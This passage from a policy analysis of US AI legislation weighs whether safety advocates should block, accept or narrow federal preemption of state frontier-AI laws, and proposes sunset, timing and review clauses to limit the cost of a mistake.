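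The last weeks of the outgoing Congress are an unusually good time to block a broad federal ceiling. If Trump signed one in December 2026, Democrats could not repeal it before 2029 without the president's consent or two-thirds of both chambers. If opponents blocked it, Democratic committee chairs would be unlikely to revive it in the next two years. Setting *r* and *b* to zero until 2029, then to 0.02 and 0.30, raises the value of the block from 1.9 to 2.9 years of harm. But the threat may be small. In October, Hashim and Irwin expected none of the AI bills under discussion to pass by the end of the year. A group could watch the year-end bills closely without devoting most of its staff to them.

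Forecasts for 2027 differ. Hashim expects a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing to pass in the first few months, and thinks Trump might sign it after such a heavy defeat. AsiaOne gives any AI legislation "steep odds" while Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Before the election, Bloomberg Tax's *Scenario Planning Lookahead for the 120th Congress* (2026) judged that Democrats almost certainly could not override a Trump veto. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto as a way to get light-touch rules instead of heavy ones.

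Democrats also disagree among themselves. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) contrasts progressives who want to curb superintelligence and halt new data centers with moderates such as Scott Peters, who called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". The most likely federal law before 2029 is probably one that Trump can present as his own. He has already moved somewhat toward regulation, since his White House task force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

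Committee control has value even if no bill becomes law, because it lets Democrats demand documents and call AI executives to testify under oath without needing the president's signature. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways their designers did not intend. The answers could supply the evidence needed for a later bill.

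Supporters will need to defend any law that passes in 2027. New federal programs are most vulnerable in their early years and after a change of party control, which could next happen in January 2029. Until then, a Democratic Congress can refuse to take up any repeal bill, so the main danger will be that the administration neglects the law.

The starting date matters for the same reason. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills Democrats will bring into the new Congress, would take effect 18 months after enactment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If Trump signed it in July 2027, those provisions would begin in January 2029, just as a new president arrived. Opponents could then ask for a delay before any company had spent much on complying, as they did in Colorado. AI time horizons would also have grown 32-fold by then, at the pace METR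 reported in November. Sponsors would do better to start the simplest duties, such as incident reporting, within months and delay only the parts that need a new agency.

### What the state laws suggest about passing bills

The series of state acts on frontier AI is the best test of a strategy of passing laws. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them.

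Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the general duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the audits. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, requires reports of serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. It largely copied California's transparency provisions but set higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million compared with California's $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It also gave a state agency some power to write more detailed rules. Illinois passed a third version in 2026 that added annual outside audits. The federal draft of June 2026 borrowed the states' basic structure and also proposed licensing the auditors.

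The veto of SB 1047 delayed mandatory audits by about two years, since they would have begun in California in 2026 and will now begin in Illinois in 2028. The bill's opponents have also avoided its general duty of care and shutdown requirement so far.

SB 53 imposes only modest duties, but it also helped supporters of regulation in other ways. It gave other legislators tested wording and made it harder to argue that any state rule would drive developers away. These benefits are a good reason to pass a modest law when a strong one cannot pass.

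But copied wording doesn't prove that California's law caused the others. New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, and Governor Hochul later revised it to resemble California's. AI was also becoming more capable and less popular, which would have encouraged legislators to act even without California's law. The record supports, at most, the claim that an early law shapes the content of later ones.

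The sequence also depended on the Senate's rejection of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, which came only 90 days before Newsom signed SB 53. Blocking a limit on state laws is worth more to a group that then gets such laws passed.

There may soon be more chances to pass state AI laws. Bracy reports that Democrats also won governorships, attorney general posts and several state legislative chambers in November, which could revive stalled AI bills. One obstacle is the Trump administration, which has helped kill bills in Utah and Florida. A few hundred thousand dollars may matter more in a state capital than in Washington, where thousands of lobbyists already work on AI.

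### Whether to accept preemption

Advocates of strong AI rules disagree about preemption. Some would block it entirely. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs said they disliked the original FRONTIER Act because of preemption, and Hashim and Irwin found that many Democrats considered it a nonstarter. Others object mainly to getting too little in return. *The Federal AI Policy Framework* welcomes parts of one federal proposal but rejects it because it would displace the most important state laws and offer "essentially nothing" in their place.

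The record since 2025 favors holding out. Late in the 2025 fight over the defense bill, Nathan Leamer, who runs a group funded by AI investors, endorsed a framework that people would have considered too expansive six months earlier, as Transformer noted. By December 2026 there were three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

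One of these bills may have lost its Republican support because it no longer preempts state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, and another Republican, Scott Franklin, was among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan's revised version removes preemption, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of AI regulation, has said there will be no national framework unless Democrats get serious about preemption.

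Bullock and the policy writer Anton Leicht are more willing to make a trade, partly because both think the federal government needs to start building expertise now. Bullock prefers one-to-one preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces state audit rules, a federal reporting rule replaces state reporting rules, and all other state laws stay in force. He believes most of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate such a deal if the text were clear. Broader preemption also creates unnecessary enemies, such as child-safety groups, which have no reason to give up state laws in exchange for a bill about catastrophic risk.

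The main obstacle to this kind of trade is disagreement about what a clause would do. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* calls the June draft's preemption "extremely narrow", whereas Bullock called the same clause "sweeping". Out of Control still says there is more room than ever for a deal. If both sides sincerely want narrow preemption, neither would lose anything by listing the affected state laws, and the list would settle most of the argument.

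The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has published a case for going more slowly. States would regulate first, and Congress would preempt fairly narrow categories over several years, as it saw which state laws caused trouble. This keeps more options open than a single bargain, but Congress would have to return to the subject several times, which it often fails to do.

Supporters of a federal floor want national requirements that preserve state authority. The Center for American Progress (2025) proposed one that would prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI and let states go further. The SAFE AI Act follows this approach for frontier models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce secretary block a dangerous release. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect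 allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release, while Trahan's new FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely each bill is to pass. Suppose a strong floor is worth 10 to a safety group, and a narrow trade is worth 6 after subtracting the value of the state laws it would displace. The group should then pursue the floor if it is at least 60% as likely to pass as the trade. If the trade has a 50% chance of passing by the end of 2028 and the floor has a 20% chance, the trade is better because its expected value is 3 and the floor's is 2. If the floor's chance rises to 35%, its expected value becomes 3.5 and the group should pursue it instead.

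The November election improved the odds of a floor, and Democratic leaders can now keep an unwanted ceiling off the agenda, so it is reasonable to seek a floor first. If no Republican senators have agreed to support one by late 2027, a one-to-one trade will look better, because any further delay would leave federal officials less time to learn the work.

### Clauses that make a mistake less costly

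Negotiators who can't agree on the odds can sometimes agree on terms that limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. For example, they can put an end date on the preemption of state law but not on the federal duties. Under the draft federal bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the limits on state law would expire after three years and everything else would remain in force.

An end date helps less when a law does most of its harm early. With *d* at 0.20, a three-year ceiling that Congress never renewed would still do 45% as much harm as a permanent one. Narrowing what the clause covers is therefore important too.

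The timing of one-to-one preemption matters too. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws at once, although the federal auditing market would take years to develop. Congress could fix this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. Illinois's audits, for example, would continue until licensed federal auditors began work. This would give companies a reason to want the federal program running quickly.

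Congress could also require a review when something specific happens. The June draft would have required officials to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2028, whether to update key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But recommendations are easy to ignore, so a review works better if inaction has a consequence. In 1999 Congress threatened to create a national licensing body for insurance agents unless a majority of states made their licensing rules uniform or reciprocal within three years. Enough states complied by 2002 to prevent its creation.

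An AI statute could put the same kind of pressure on federal officials. State authority might return automatically if the Commerce Department missed its deadline for audit rules, or if a frontier model caused a disaster above a stated size. Drafters would need to choose events that a court could easily verify, because companies would spend years contesting a vague trigger such as "a significant increase in risk."

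Companies will offer less in exchange for preemption that they might lose. A safety group that is confident in a bill's federal duties may therefore prefer to drop a review clause and ask for stronger audits. If the group doubts that the administration will enforce those duties, the automatic return of state authority is worth more than another federal requirement that might also go unenforced.
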